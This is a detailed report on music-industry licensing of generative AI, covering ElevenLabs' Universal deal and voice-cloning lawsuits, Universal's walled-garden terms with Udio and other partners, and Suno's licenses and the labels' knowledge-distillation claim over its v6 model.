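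The Universal deal seems unlikely to have raised Kobalt's terms yet. The new platform had no known revenue by December 2026, and its license looks more like a separate agreement than an improved version of the old one.

Kobalt may have a more direct way to benefit. If one of its writers has a share in a song recorded by a Universal artist, ElevenLabs will usually need Kobalt's permission to offer that song for remixing. Kobalt could set a price for that permission without relying on the older clause. It represents so many hits that the platform would be missing a good deal of popular music if Kobalt refused.

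Hubert told clients that more of their songs would become eligible for Eleven Music if ElevenLabs licensed the recordings of those songs from other partners. Universal is now a partner, but its agreement apparently does not put its recordings into Eleven Music, so a Kobalt song on a Universal record is probably no more eligible than before.

### The people who say ElevenLabs took their voices

ElevenLabs' record on speech is more disputed than its record on music. Audiobook narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett sued the company over voice cloning in a federal court in Delaware in August 2024, and it later settled. *Actors Say AI Co. ElevenLabs Cloned Their Voices* (Pappas, 2024) reported that the disputed voices were "Bella" and "Adam", which ElevenLabs let customers use for free. The narrators accused the company of misusing their identities, getting around technical protections on copyrighted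 recordings, and removing information about who owned the recordings.

Both sides told the judge in August 2025 that they had reached a settlement after mediation. It was the first settlement in any of the 48 copyright lawsuits then filed against AI companies, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Parties in Vacker v. Eleven Labs tell judge they’ve reached a settlement* (2025). They formally ended the case in November with the *Joint Stipulation of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025), which means the plaintiffs cannot bring the same claims again. Each side paid its own legal costs. The terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether ElevenLabs paid the narrators or changed how it collects recordings.

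A second case could affect far more people. On May 11, 2026, seven journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators sued ElevenLabs in Chicago on behalf of themselves and others. Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026), filed by their law firm, alleges that ElevenLabs trained its voice models on their recordings and extracted their voiceprints, mathematical descriptions of what makes each voice distinctive. An Illinois law on biometric information requires a company to give written notice and obtain written consent before it collects a voiceprint. The plaintiffs say ElevenLabs did neither.

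The plaintiffs don't have direct proof that ElevenLabs used their recordings. They allege this "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet show. They argue that the models needed many hours of clear speech, that their own work was easy to find online, and that ElevenLabs has never published a list of its sources. These points make the claim plausible, but they would apply to almost any professional narrator. ElevenLabs presumably has records that could settle the question, and the plaintiffs may get to see them if the case goes far enough.

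The plaintiffs also use the company's music licenses against it. ElevenLabs said it had trained Eleven Music on licensed data, and named Merlin and Kobalt as partners. The plaintiffs point out that it made no similar statement about its voice models, which earn most of its money. The contrast shows that ElevenLabs was willing to describe its training data when that helped sell a product. It doesn't prove that the company used recordings without permission, because a company can keep quiet about its sources for other reasons, such as confidentiality agreements.

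ElevenLabs has said little in reply. *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors* (Meisel, 2026) reported that none of the nine technology companies the same group sued that week answered requests for comment. By August the defendants were arguing that the plaintiffs had not shown that anyone used their recordings, so the Illinois law might not apply, according to The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026), which quoted Apple and Meta but not ElevenLabs. The case was still open when ElevenLabs signed with Universal in September.

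The law allows $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. The plaintiffs accuse ElevenLabs of breaking five provisions and say that each should count, which would mean up to $25,000 a person. If a court agreed and, hypothetically, 10,000 people qualified, the total could reach $250 million, which ElevenLabs could probably survive paying.

The other remedy the plaintiffs want could be more disruptive, because the court would order ElevenLabs to destroy its voice models or retrain them without the disputed recordings. The plaintiffs say music generation is among the products that depend on what those models learned about voices, but they offer little evidence for that. If the planned platform uses the same models to imitate singers, the order could affect it too.

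No record label or music publisher appears to have sued ElevenLabs, so Universal had no known lawsuit to settle with it. The plaintiffs in the Delaware case included a book author, Vaughn Heppner, and the company Iron Tower Press, but no music company. Universal had sued Udio, by contrast, before licensing music to it, and was still suing Suno when it signed with ElevenLabs.

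## What does Universal ask of an AI partner?

Universal set the pattern for its AI licenses with Udio, the song generator it had sued in June 2024. The two companies settled on October 29, 2025, and announced that they would build a new service together. Artists would choose whether to take part, and fans could rework participating artists' songs as long as the results stayed inside the service. That last condition, known as a walled garden, became the main point of dispute between Universal and Suno. ElevenLabs does not appear to have accepted this condition for the music products it already sells.

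### What Udio agreed to

Udio paid Universal an undisclosed amount in what Universal Music Group (2025) called a "compensatory legal settlement", and in return received licenses for recordings and compositions. Udio would launch a new subscription service in 2026, using a model trained only on authorized and licensed music.

Customers would be able to remix songs, combine them, change their tempo and swap in the voices of artists who had agreed to that use, according to a source close to the deal in a report carried by Radio X. Participating artists and songwriters would earn money for the training and for the tracks customers made.

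Artists would control how customers used their recordings, according to *AI Music With Major-Label Support*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A singer might allow a change of genre but refuse voice imitation. Udio remained free to sign other labels, and by May 2026 it had added Warner, Merlin, Kobalt and Believe.

According to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff*, the Music Artists Coalition asked what would happen if the songwriters or performers on a track disagreed about AI training. Universal and Udio's announcement did not address this. The Artist Rights Alliance called the settlement a positive step but doubted that it would protect independent artists and session musicians.

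In Billboard's *UMG’s Chief Digital Officer Talks Udio Deal, Suno Lawsuit* (2026), Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, says the idea for the new product came from Udio and credits its chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, with quickly proposing a new direction for the company. He also concedes that "litigation is the mother of invention". Udio had about 25 employees, and it had fewer users and less capital than Suno, which weakened its bargaining position with the labels, according to WBUR's *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry* (2026).

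Sanchez also has a commercial explanation. He said in Music Business Worldwide's *Udio CEO Andrew Sanchez on ‘walled gardens’ in AI music* that more than 90% of users ask for something in the style of a favorite artist or song. If that is right, Udio's licenses will let it openly offer what most of its customers already wanted. The figure also suggests that much of the old service's appeal came from artists who had not agreed to take part.

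### How the downloads ended

Udio switched off downloads on the day it announced the deal. In *A New Era of Music*, Sanchez called this a "significant sacrifice" and offered subscribers extra credits to make new songs, which were little use to people who wanted to keep the songs they had already made. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025) reported that customers could no longer put their tracks on streaming services or use them in personal content. Many complained on Reddit, and an unknown number of paying users left.

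Udio ended downloads, then partly relented over the weekend after complaints. It reopened them for 48 hours from 11 a.m. Eastern time on Monday, November 3, so that people could save their past work, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. This window is often called a grace period, although it began after downloads had already ended.

Songs that users saved during the window kept their old terms, including the right to commercial use, according to VCPost's *Udio Users Scramble to Save Creations as Universal Settlement Forces Policy Shift* (2025). So some music made with the model Universal sued over can stay in circulation. There may be a lot of it, because Udio once generated about 864,000 tracks a day.

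### How a walled garden works

The AI model runs on the company's servers, which generate a track and stream it to the customer's app, but the company doesn't offer a file to download. Spotify works in much the same way, since its subscribers can listen to a song but do not get a copy to use elsewhere.

A determined customer can still copy music off the platform by recording the sound from a phone or using stream-ripping software. The company therefore needs ways to recognize a track after it has left the platform. Universal and Udio promised "fingerprinting, filtering, and other measures" but did not explain them.

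Fingerprinting software usually calculates a short signature from the sound of a track and stores it in a database. If someone uploads the track to a streaming service, the service can calculate the signature again, find the match and block the upload. This works well for copies, but it can miss a new performance of the same song. Universal and Sony have said they would use technology from SoundPatrol, which compares embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a piece of music, so that similar pieces get similar numbers. The software can then flag a track that is related to an original even if it contains none of the original sound. The operator still has to choose how similar two tracks must be before the software flags one. If the threshold is too low, it will catch innocent songs in the same style, and if it is too high, it will miss well-disguised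 copies.

Filtering happens before the customer hears a track. The service could refuse a request for a singer who has not opted in, or check the finished track. It could also add a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies where the track came from. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify and Universal Music Group strike landmark deal* mentioned a patent portfolio linked to Universal that covers watermarking, artist approval and automated division of revenue. Watermarks are most useful for tracks that have left the service, so Universal may be preparing to let more of them leave.

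Sanchez expects something similar. He said there might be ways to take songs off Udio in "two years, five years", if the rights holders were comfortable with it, and he mentioned DJs and music producers as possible users. When asked about the music industry's failed attempts to copy-protect CDs, he described the closed system as a best effort. He said artists could still have imitations of their voices taken down elsewhere, and that a federal right of publicity would make this easier.

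### Why Universal wants the music to stay inside

Nash's main argument is that if fans could export their remixes, they would post them on social media, Spotify and Apple Music, where the remixes would compete with the artist whose songs and name made them attractive.

This could cost an artist money. Suppose a streaming service has a royalty pool of $1 million for 100 million plays, or one cent per play. A singer's songs get 1 million plays and earn $10,000. Fans then upload remixes of her songs that get 300,000 plays, of which 200,000 would otherwise have gone to her originals and 100,000 to other artists.

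| Who gets credit for the remix plays | Singer's plays | Singer's royalties | Uploaders' royalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are no remixes | 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| The fans who uploaded them | 800,000 | $8,000 | $3,000 |
| The singer | 1,100,000 | $11,000 | $0 |

The singer loses $2,000 if the uploaders collect the royalties, but gains $1,000 if the service credits the plays to her. In both cases the remixes are on an ordinary streaming service, outside a walled garden. The harm Nash describes therefore depends largely on who gets paid for the plays. A walled garden prevents this harm, but so would a reliable system for recognizing remixes and paying the right people. The singer's gain in the last row comes from other artists, unless the remix service brings new money into the pool.

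Universal fought this kind of dilution before it signed with Udio. It withdrew its music from TikTok in early 2024 and restored it about three months later. Nash told Billboard that TikTok had proposed paying for AI-generated content on the same basis as artists' music, and that Universal considered this "a hill we would die on".

Another reason he gave for the wall is that Universal has to persuade artists to opt in, and he didn't think it would be "a very compelling pitch" if fans could take the results and release them elsewhere. There is some evidence that artists are hard to persuade. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Spotify and Universal have been meeting artists individually to recruit them for Spotify's remix tool, and that current stars have been harder to sign than some veteran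 acts. If artists are hesitant about a tool with controls, they would probably be more hesitant about one without them.

The competition argument is weaker for entirely new songs, which don't use a particular artist's recording or name. Nash played down demand for them at a conference in spring 2026, saying there was "no audience" for a huge increase in AI output, as Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s Michael Nash takes aim at ‘false narrative of artist replacement’* reported. If he is right, exporting such songs probably wouldn't threaten human artists much. But the AI acts that Grainge described in the blues charts have evidently found listeners, and Universal has a better case for restricting such music if it can draw an audience.

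### The argument for "open studios"

Paul Sinclair, Suno's chief music officer and a former Warner executive, answered Universal on February 2, 2026, in a LinkedIn post titled "Open Studios, not walled gardens". He argued that closed systems would have prevented music streaming, the legal use of songs in user-made content, and hits by people recording in their bedrooms. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal and Suno are in a PR battle over ‘walled gardens’* described the exchange. Suno's business depends on whether AI music must stay inside closed systems, because its customers can download their songs and its November 2025 license from Warner let them keep doing so.

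Streaming is a poor example for Sinclair's argument because it is a closed system in Nash's sense. A Spotify subscriber can save an album for a flight but can't move the files to another app, and few people seem to mind. Streaming was attractive because almost every label's music was available in one place. A remix service with songs from one major label would lack that advantage, with or without downloads.

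User-made content is a better example, because people have posted billions of videos with songs they don't own, and the labels eventually found ways to license this use and earn money from it. Nash counts Universal's licensing of user content on YouTube and its deal with Meta among the company's innovations. Universal let fans use its music on open platforms because those platforms could identify the songs and pay for them. It could do the same with AI remixes once it trusts the technology.

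The bedroom producers also support Sinclair's case, but they mostly used software to make their own songs and then released them. Nash objected to fans releasing new versions of other people's songs. The two men were to some extent arguing about different products, because Suno mainly makes new songs and Universal was describing a service built around existing ones. They disagree more directly about training. Universal is suing Suno for allegedly using its recordings without permission, and a walled garden alone would not resolve that complaint.

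### Would users go somewhere else?

Some people in the industry worry that strict rules will send users to services that ignore them. Tim Ingham, the founder of Music Business Worldwide, suggested that Warner may have let Suno keep its downloads for fear of losing the market to unregulated foreign competitors. Reddit users made the same prediction after the Warner deal, and one wrote that a Chinese model would soon "fill the gap".

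The reaction to Udio's change shows that some customers will leave when they lose downloads, but not where they went or how many stopped making AI music. These customers had paid for a product that let them keep their songs, then suddenly lost that right. People who join a remix service knowing that the songs stay there may object less.

A rival would also have to offer something comparable. Many generators can make cheap backing tracks, so blocking downloads on one service does little to keep customers who just want those. Only a licensed service can let fans remix a hit with the artist's approval. But many fans may not care about approval, and anyone can run an openly released model on their own computer, where no label can block downloads.

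Universal bears less of this risk than its partners do. If customers leave Udio, it loses their subscriptions immediately, while Universal still has its streaming income and its other licensees. Universal would suffer more if unlicensed tracks became popular on the big streaming services, so it has asked those services to limit them. It needs those limits as well as the walled garden, which has no effect on companies that never signed a license.

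### What the other partners may do with a recording

Universal's terms vary considerably across its agreements with Spotify, the remix app Hook, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the music software company Splice. Its other partners in AI music include Stability AI and Klay.

| Partner | Announced | Alter a recording | Train on it or analyze it | Where the results can go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Udio | October 29, 2025 | Yes, with the artist's permission | Train, on licensed music | Only inside Udio |
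| Splice | December 19, 2025 | No catalog license announced; artists may supply their own sounds | Not stated | Not stated |
| NVIDIA | January 6, 2026 | Not stated | Analyze; whether it may also train is unclear | The analysis is for search and discovery |
| Spotify | May 21, 2026 | Yes, covers and remixes of participating artists | Not stated | On Spotify, where all users can play them |
| Hook | August 19, 2026 | Yes, remixes and mashups | Not stated; makes no new tracks | Social media, where the artist allows it |
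| ElevenLabs | September 10, 2026 | Yes, on the planned platform | Not stated | Not stated |

Spotify's tool will be a paid addition to its Premium subscription. Spotify has licenses from Universal for both recordings and compositions. A fan might use the tool to turn a folk song into a dance track, or to hear the song as if another artist were singing it. In late October 2026, Spotify was planning to launch the tool in early 2027 and considering a price of $4 to $5 a month. It intends to pay remix royalties to the original artists and count remix plays toward the original songs on its charts. This resembles the last row of the royalty example. Spotify's co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, has used the same reasoning to promote the tool, saying that a fan's remix increases the original artist's share of the streaming pool.

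In January 2026, Nash named Spotify as one of the places where he did not want fans posting AI derivatives. Four months later, Universal licensed Spotify to make them itself. The two positions are compatible because Spotify's version keeps the remixes under its control and pays the artists. But Spotify has hundreds of millions of users, so an artist who dislikes a popular remix may not find much comfort in knowing that it can't be posted elsewhere.

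Hook's terms differ more from Udio's. Fans use the app to remix official recordings into minute-long clips, according to Variety's *Hook, AI-Powered Music Remixing App, Strikes UMG Deal* (2026), and they can share them on social media. Hook had described itself in February as an "open platform" connected to TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and SoundCloud. Universal's artists and rights holders decide which songs fans can use, which features they get and where the clips can go, as Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music Group partners with Hook to license fan-created content* reported. The artists and rights holders earn money when a fan makes a clip and again when someone shares it, because Hook tracks every creation, according to Music Week's *UMG strikes landmark partnership with social music platform Hook*.

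The Hook deal is a clear exception to the rule Nash described in January, because Universal now allows some AI-assisted versions of its songs to circulate outside the service that made them. A one-minute clip is probably less likely than a full-length remix to replace the original song, and it may send people to the original. Universal had also tested the idea through more than 30 promotional campaigns its labels had run with Hook.

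NVIDIA's agreement is mainly about understanding music. Its Music Flamingo model analyzes songs up to 15 minutes long and describes their chords, instruments, lyrics and mood. Universal Music Group (2026) said the two companies were "extending" the model to help fans find music, and would also work on ways to credit artists and set up a program for artists to design creative tools. Extending the model could include training it on Universal's catalog. TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia and UMG team up on ‘ethical AI’ for music* (2026), which put the catalog at more than 3 million tracks, described the work that way, but the companies did not say so in their announcement. NVIDIA's researchers had trained the original model on about 2 million songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s latest major AI partnership arrives via tech giant NVIDIA*.

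The NVIDIA announcement does not mention artists opting in. Grainge's October 2025 consent policy covers artists' voices, as well as models that make new songs out of an artist's existing ones. It does not cover software that only describes a recording, so Universal could let NVIDIA analyze an artist's work without asking the artist.

The Splice agreement is the least definite. Splice sells sounds and software to musicians, and it agreed with Universal to a "joint exploration" of AI tools, according to Universal Music Group (2025). One idea is for Universal's artists to bring their own sounds into Splice's software, perhaps as virtual instruments. Customers can already use the output of Splice's own AI tools commercially, as Music Business Worldwide's *Splice launches AI tools that compensate sample creators* reported. A walled garden would make little sense for a professional tool, because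 producers need to be able to release the tracks they make with it.

### Did ElevenLabs get easier terms?

ElevenLabs' planned platform looks similar to Udio's and Spotify's. Its download rules are still undisclosed, but most of Universal's recent deals suggest that fans will not be able to export their tracks freely.

The larger difference is in how the deals affected each company's existing products. Udio kept its generator running but had to stop customers from downloading songs, even those unrelated to any Universal artist. ElevenLabs can keep selling ElevenMusic and its Music API for commercial use, and Universal does not appear to have required any changes to them.

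This could mean that Universal has relaxed its rule. Grainge warned staff in an early 2026 memo against "validating business models" that disrespect artists' work and fill streaming services with low-quality AI tracks. A license from the largest record company gives ElevenLabs credibility, and ElevenLabs' open generator can add more AI tracks to those services. Grainge also seemed to emphasize the walled garden less by October. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Lucian Grainge glaubt nicht daran, dass KI echte Musiker:innen ersetzen wird*, reported that Grainge's principles for Suno were opt-in, fair pay, appreciation of artists' work, and respect for Universal and its leadership. A ban on downloads was not among them, though an interview is not a full set of negotiating terms.

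It seems more likely that Universal has restricted only the use of its own catalog. In January, Nash objected to people exporting derivatives of artists' content, and ElevenLabs' existing products are not supposed to contain Universal's songs or imitate its singers. ElevenLabs says it trained its music model on licensed music, so Universal had no obvious legal claim against the generator. It did have a claim against Udio's, and could demand an end to downloads as a condition of settling. ElevenLabs was also in a much stronger negotiating position than Udio, with about 450 employees and revenue from many other products.

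Universal's treatment of Suno complicates this explanation. Suno says it trained its latest models without Universal recordings, yet Universal has sued over the new version too, according to Schwarzkopp. Keeping Universal's music out of a generator evidently doesn't always satisfy the company. Grainge maintains that Suno used copyrighted music without a license, and Universal is not known to have accused ElevenLabs of the same.

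The contract could contain limits that neither company has announced. ElevenLabs may have promised to block requests for music that sounds too much like a Universal artist, or to restrict how many ElevenMusic tracks reach streaming services. Universal may have agreed to let some artists allow downloads from the planned platform, as it did with sharing on Hook. Customers will see whether the platform offers downloads when it opens, but any limits on ElevenLabs' other products may stay private.

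## How did Suno win licenses while still being sued?

Suno got its first major-label license in November 2025, when Warner Music Group settled its claims against Suno and licensed its music to the company. Warner had sued in June 2024, along with Universal and Sony, over Suno's training. Warner could settle only its own claims, so Universal and Sony continued the lawsuit.

Suno later signed licenses with the music company BMG and the distributor Believe, and in September 2026 it released new models under those licenses. Universal and Sony sued it again nine days later.

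### What Warner agreed to

Suno promised to launch "new, more advanced and licensed models" in 2026 and retire its old ones at the same time, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*. It would also restrict downloads. Free users could play and share their songs but not download them, and paying users would have a monthly download limit but could buy more. Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, assured customers that downloading "isn't going away", Hollywood Entertainment News' *AI-Music Heavyweight Suno Partners With Warner Music Group After Lawsuit Settlement* reported. Users of Suno Studio, the company's production software, would still have unlimited downloads.

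The limits took effect on September 3, 2026. Pro subscribers can download 20 songs a month and Premier subscribers 60, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with Believe* (2026). In *A New Partnership with Believe and TuneCore* (2026), Shulman wrote that Suno designed the limits "to prevent mass distribution to streaming services".

The limits will probably do more to stop individual spammers than to reduce the total number of AI-generated tracks. A person who uploads thousands of tracks from one account would hit the limit quickly, unless they used Suno Studio. But Grainge's estimate of 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day comes to about 2.7 million a month. Just 135,000 Pro subscribers could produce that many if they used their full allowance, and Suno has more than 2 million paying subscribers.

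Warner's artists and songwriters can choose whether Suno's customers may use their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions in new AI songs, according to TheWrap's *Warner Music Group Settles $500 Million Suno Lawsuit, Sets AI Partnership*. They may not have the same choice about training. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, said in September 2026 that Warner had "figured out which music to hand over" for training, and he described the selection as the rights holder's job. Warner may still have asked its artists first.

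Neither company disclosed the financial terms. Suno also bought Songkick, a concert-listings service, from Warner as part of the deal, so some of the money may have been for that business. Universal and Sony asked for the settlement terms in their own case against Suno, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add 61000 copyrighted works to Suno lawsuit*. Their license talks with Suno had reportedly stalled.

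### Why Warner accepted what Universal refused

Universal's agreement with Udio and Warner's with Suno both allow fans to rework songs by artists who opt in. They differ mainly in what happens to the generator that makes entirely new songs. According to Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with “music industry partners”* (2026), Udio won Universal over by offering to replace its generator with a closed remix service, while Suno wants to offer both. The trade publication presumed that this was why Universal was still suing Suno.

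Suno already offered downloads without a license from Warner and would have continued unless a court stopped it, so Warner could not have ended them by refusing a license. By settling, Warner gave up a chance of winning damages and perhaps a court order against Suno. In return, Warner got download limits, a promise to retire the models it had sued over, and a share of future revenue.

Warner also had a financial reason to settle that its rivals did not. If Suno's tracks take listeners away from human artists, every record company loses some streaming income, but Suno pays only the companies that license to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that streaming services pay out $1 billion, AI tracks collect 0.5% of it, and Suno pays Warner $2 million for a license.

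| | Share of streaming | Lost to AI tracks | Received from Suno | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner | 15% | $750,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,250,000 gain |
| Universal | 30% | $1,500,000 | $0 | $1,500,000 loss |
| Everyone else | 55% | $2,750,000 | $0 | $2,750,000 loss |

Warner makes a net gain even though the music business as a whole has lost $5 million and received $2 million. Universal has more streaming income to protect, so it would need a larger payment than Warner to break even. There is no evidence that Warner made this calculation, but it shows why two companies with the same objection to AI music could reach different decisions.

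Believe's chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, said in April 2026 that AI-generated music accounted for less than 0.5% of streams, despite its large share of uploads. If that is right, Warner risked little streaming revenue in the short term by letting Suno keep offering downloads. Universal seems more worried that the share could grow.

### How BMG and Believe followed

On August 12, 2026, BMG signed an agreement with Suno that covers BMG's recordings and publishing and settles claims over Suno's past use of both. BMG is much smaller than the major labels, but it was the second company to accept payment for past use and license future use.

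Believe changed its position more sharply. On April 30 it had begun blocking Suno's tracks from the streaming services it supplies, directly and through TuneCore, its service for artists who release their own music. Music Business Worldwide's *Believe and TuneCore are blocking distribution of Generative AI tracks* reported that Believe classed Suno among the "pirate studios", its term for AI services without licenses. Ladegaillerie said Believe's detection software was 99% reliable and could identify which model had made a track. He thought Suno was unlikely to get licenses for the models it had already trained, and said music from those models would stay illegal for the foreseeable future.

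On September 8, Believe announced a license under which Suno would include music from "participating" artists and labels in its new models, and artists who agreed would be paid (Believe, 2026). Unlike Warner's published terms, these seem to require consent for training itself. But the announcement refers to artists and labels together, so it is unclear who decides when an artist and their label disagree.

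Ladegaillerie had already said in April that "open" AI platforms, which allow downloads, were great for artists as long as they had licenses and paid fairly for training. He thought walled gardens suited fans who wanted to experiment with an artist's work, but not artists who used AI to make their own. He opposed unlicensed training, and Suno had promised to retire the models he objected to. Believe's new policy covers only tracks from the licensed models, so it did not lift the block on songs that customers had made with the old ones.

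TuneCore may also have had a commercial reason to accept Suno's new tracks, since doing so lets it compete for customers it had been turning away. Music Business Worldwide cited a review of 1,551 AI-made recordings, which found that Suno had produced more than 90% of the most popular AI tracks on streaming services. DistroKid, a competitor of TuneCore, had distributed over 75% of them. Ladegaillerie acknowledged that TuneCore had drawn some criticism on musicians' forums for the block.

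| | Warner | BMG | Believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 2025 | August 12, 2026 | September 8, 2026 |
| Earlier dispute | Lawsuit, now settled | Past use of its music, now settled | Had blocked Suno's tracks since April |
| Who chooses the training music | Warner | Not stated | Participating artists and labels |
| Role in the new models | Part of the original training | Suno had begun adding its music at launch | Suno was adding its music at launch |

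### What Suno says is in v6

Suno released its new v6 models on September 9, 2026, and said it would retire the old ones the same day. Paying subscribers can use the main model, v6, and v6-wild, which gives less predictable results for people who want to experiment. Anyone can use the third, v6-mini, which is faster. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* reported that users can start from text, audio, images or video, and can ask for precise changes, such as a new chorus or a single different lyric.

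Brody told Axios that Suno had trained v6 on licensed Warner music and user data, and had also applied what it learned from its earlier models. Adding BMG's and Believe's music afterwards would normally require more training, because putting a recording in a library doesn't change the model. It is unknown how much of their music Suno had used to train its models by December.

In an interview for Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026), Brody explained how v6 could be better than its predecessors without any recordings from Universal or Sony. He said much of what improves a model is "actually not the data it is trained on," and credited research, model design, and tuning based on what users like.

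That is plausible, since developers find ways to get more out of the same data. But it is also convenient for Suno, which needs to convince customers that v6 is as good as the old models and convince judges that it does not depend on the music those models were trained on.

Suno told Music Business Worldwide that by "user data" it meant preferences, not uploaded audio. Suno makes two versions of a song for each request and records signals about which one the user prefers. Its terms of service allow much more, giving Suno a permanent license to improve its models using what customers submit and the songs it generates for them.

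Customers still cannot ask v6 directly for a song in the likeness of a known artist. Brody calls the new models the first phase of Suno's work with the industry, and the second will be products built around artists who opt in. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie is already testing the idea by letting fans change the lyrics and production of his songs on Suno. Suno assigns its rights in a new song to the paying subscriber who generated it, but doesn't guarantee that copyright protects the song. Brody said some of those rights would differ for versions of existing songs.

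### The claim that v6 learned from the old models

Universal and Sony filed their second suit on September 18. It covers more than 60,000 recordings, which the labels say they identified after getting access to Suno's training data in the first case. The judge had refused to let them add so many recordings to that case and suggested a separate one, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). Most of the complaint therefore repeats their original accusation that Suno copied their recordings, many by stream ripping from YouTube, to train its models.

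The new element is Suno's v6 model, which the labels argue is "the fruit of the same poisoned tree" rather than a "fresh start", according to Schwarzkopp (2026), *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*. They accuse Suno of using knowledge distillation, which trains a new model to reproduce what an earlier one has learned.

Suppose the old model learned from thousands of records how soul ballads usually sound. A developer could use it to generate 100,000 new soul ballads and train the next model on those. The next model would pick up much of what the old one had learned about the style, from the chord changes to the sound of the drums, without training on any of the original records. As the old model generates a song, it assigns a probability to every option for the next piece. A developer who controls both models can also train the next one to match those probabilities,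 which teaches it more from each song than the finished audio would.

Suno's public statements do not rule out that it trained v6 on songs generated by its older models. Brody said the company had trained v6 "entirely from scratch", which normally means starting with random weights instead of copying them from an older model. A developer can do that and still train on songs the older model generated. Brody also said the data was different from the data behind the previous models, but songs generated by those models would be different data too.

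The labels rely partly on a statement by Shulman. According to Schwarzkopp, he said on Billboard's podcast *On The Record* that v6 was based on the earlier versions' outputs, experience and user data. Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026) reported that the labels interpret "user data" as including both the songs the old models generated and people's preferences between them.

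Preferences alone would contain very little of the music. In MusicGen's format, a three-minute song is 36,000 tokens, while a preference is one choice between two songs. But a developer usually needs the songs too, because they can't tell from the choice alone what made one version better. Suno could have used its old songs in several ways, some of which would support the labels' case better than others.

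| What Suno might have done | What v6 would have learned from | Support for the labels' claim |
|---|---|---|
| Trained v6 on songs from the old models | The songs themselves | Strong, because this is a form of distillation |
| Trained scoring software on pairs of old songs and users' choices, then tuned v6 to score well | Scores given to v6's own songs | Weaker, because v6 never receives the old songs |
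| Studied users' choices when designing v6 | Nothing directly; only the engineers learned from them | Very weak |

Suno has not said which of these it did. The labels gained access to Suno's training data in the first case, so they may eventually be able to check v6's data too.

### How Suno answered

Suno said the new claims were wrong on the facts and the law. It said it had trained v6 on licensed music from its partners, its team's accumulated work and, in Begeek's French account, its community's "creations and preferences". If that translation is accurate, the training data could have included songs generated by the old models, which goes further than the preferences Suno described at launch. But *唱片巨頭再告 Suno AI 侵權 批其新模型為「毒樹之果」* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language report, refers to the community's "interactions", which is vaguer, and neither translation is a sound basis for concluding that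 Suno admitted this.

Suno filed its formal answer on October 20. It admitted that it had trained its models on millions of recordings and had downloaded audio from YouTube with a tool called YT-DLP, but denied that this was unlawful. Its main defense is fair use. It argues that any copying happened out of public view and served to make a new product, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). It also accused the labels of misusing copyright to extend a monopoly over music.

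The labels may struggle to win on v6 even if they prove that Suno trained it on songs generated by its older models. The copyright in a recording does not cover imitations, so if those songs contain none of the original sounds, Suno can argue that it copied nothing belonging to the labels. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* reported that Suno has already noted in the first case that the labels do not appear to claim that its outputs infringe their recordings.

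The labels reply, as Schwarzkopp quotes them, that the value of their recordings passed into the old models, then into the songs those models generated, and finally into v6. That may be how v6 got some of its ability. But copyright doesn't normally protect the value of a work apart from the work itself, and a musician who learned to play from pirated records would not owe the labels a share of every later song. The labels can answer that Suno is not a musician, and that it made the intermediate songs with a product they consider unlawful. The question is fairly new, and a court could rule either way.

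Publishers might have a stronger case over v6. If Suno trained it on an old Suno song that repeats a protected melody, Suno copied the melody again.

Even if Suno retired its old models and showed that v6 involved no unlicensed copying, it would still have to defend its earlier copying in the labels' case. BMG and Warner have settled their claims over that copying, through payment or other terms, but Universal and Sony have not.

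Suno's new licenses could help the labels in court. Their complaint cites the Warner, BMG and Believe deals as proof that a market for training licenses exists, according to Schwarzkopp. Such a market would weaken Suno's fair use defense, because if AI companies commonly pay for training, a company that doesn't pay is depriving the music's owners of a fee they could have collected.

### Suno's size compared with ElevenLabs'

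Suno had more than 2 million paying subscribers and more than $300 million in annual recurring revenue as of February 2026, according to Axios. That is about $150 a year per subscriber. The company says more than 100 million people have used its service.

Investors valued Suno at $2.45 billion in November 2025, the month of the Warner settlement. In June 2026 it raised more than $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion, in a round led by the investment firm Bond Capital, according to Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026). Universal and Sony were still suing Suno at the time.

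This growth helps explain why Suno could keep its downloads when the much smaller Udio could not. Suno had money for lawyers and could offer Warner a share of large and growing revenue, so it could wait for better terms.

| | Suno | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| Major-label license | Warner | Universal |
| Other music partners | BMG, Believe | Merlin, Kobalt, Believe |
| Annual recurring revenue | Over $300 million (February 2026), mostly from music | $600 million (September 2026), with music's share undisclosed |
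| Valuation | $5.4 billion (June 2026) | $22 billion (September 2026) |
| Lawsuits by major labels | Universal and Sony | None known |

Suno's known music business is far larger than ElevenLabs'. At $9.99 a month, ElevenMusic would need about 2.5 million paying subscribers to earn $300 million a year.

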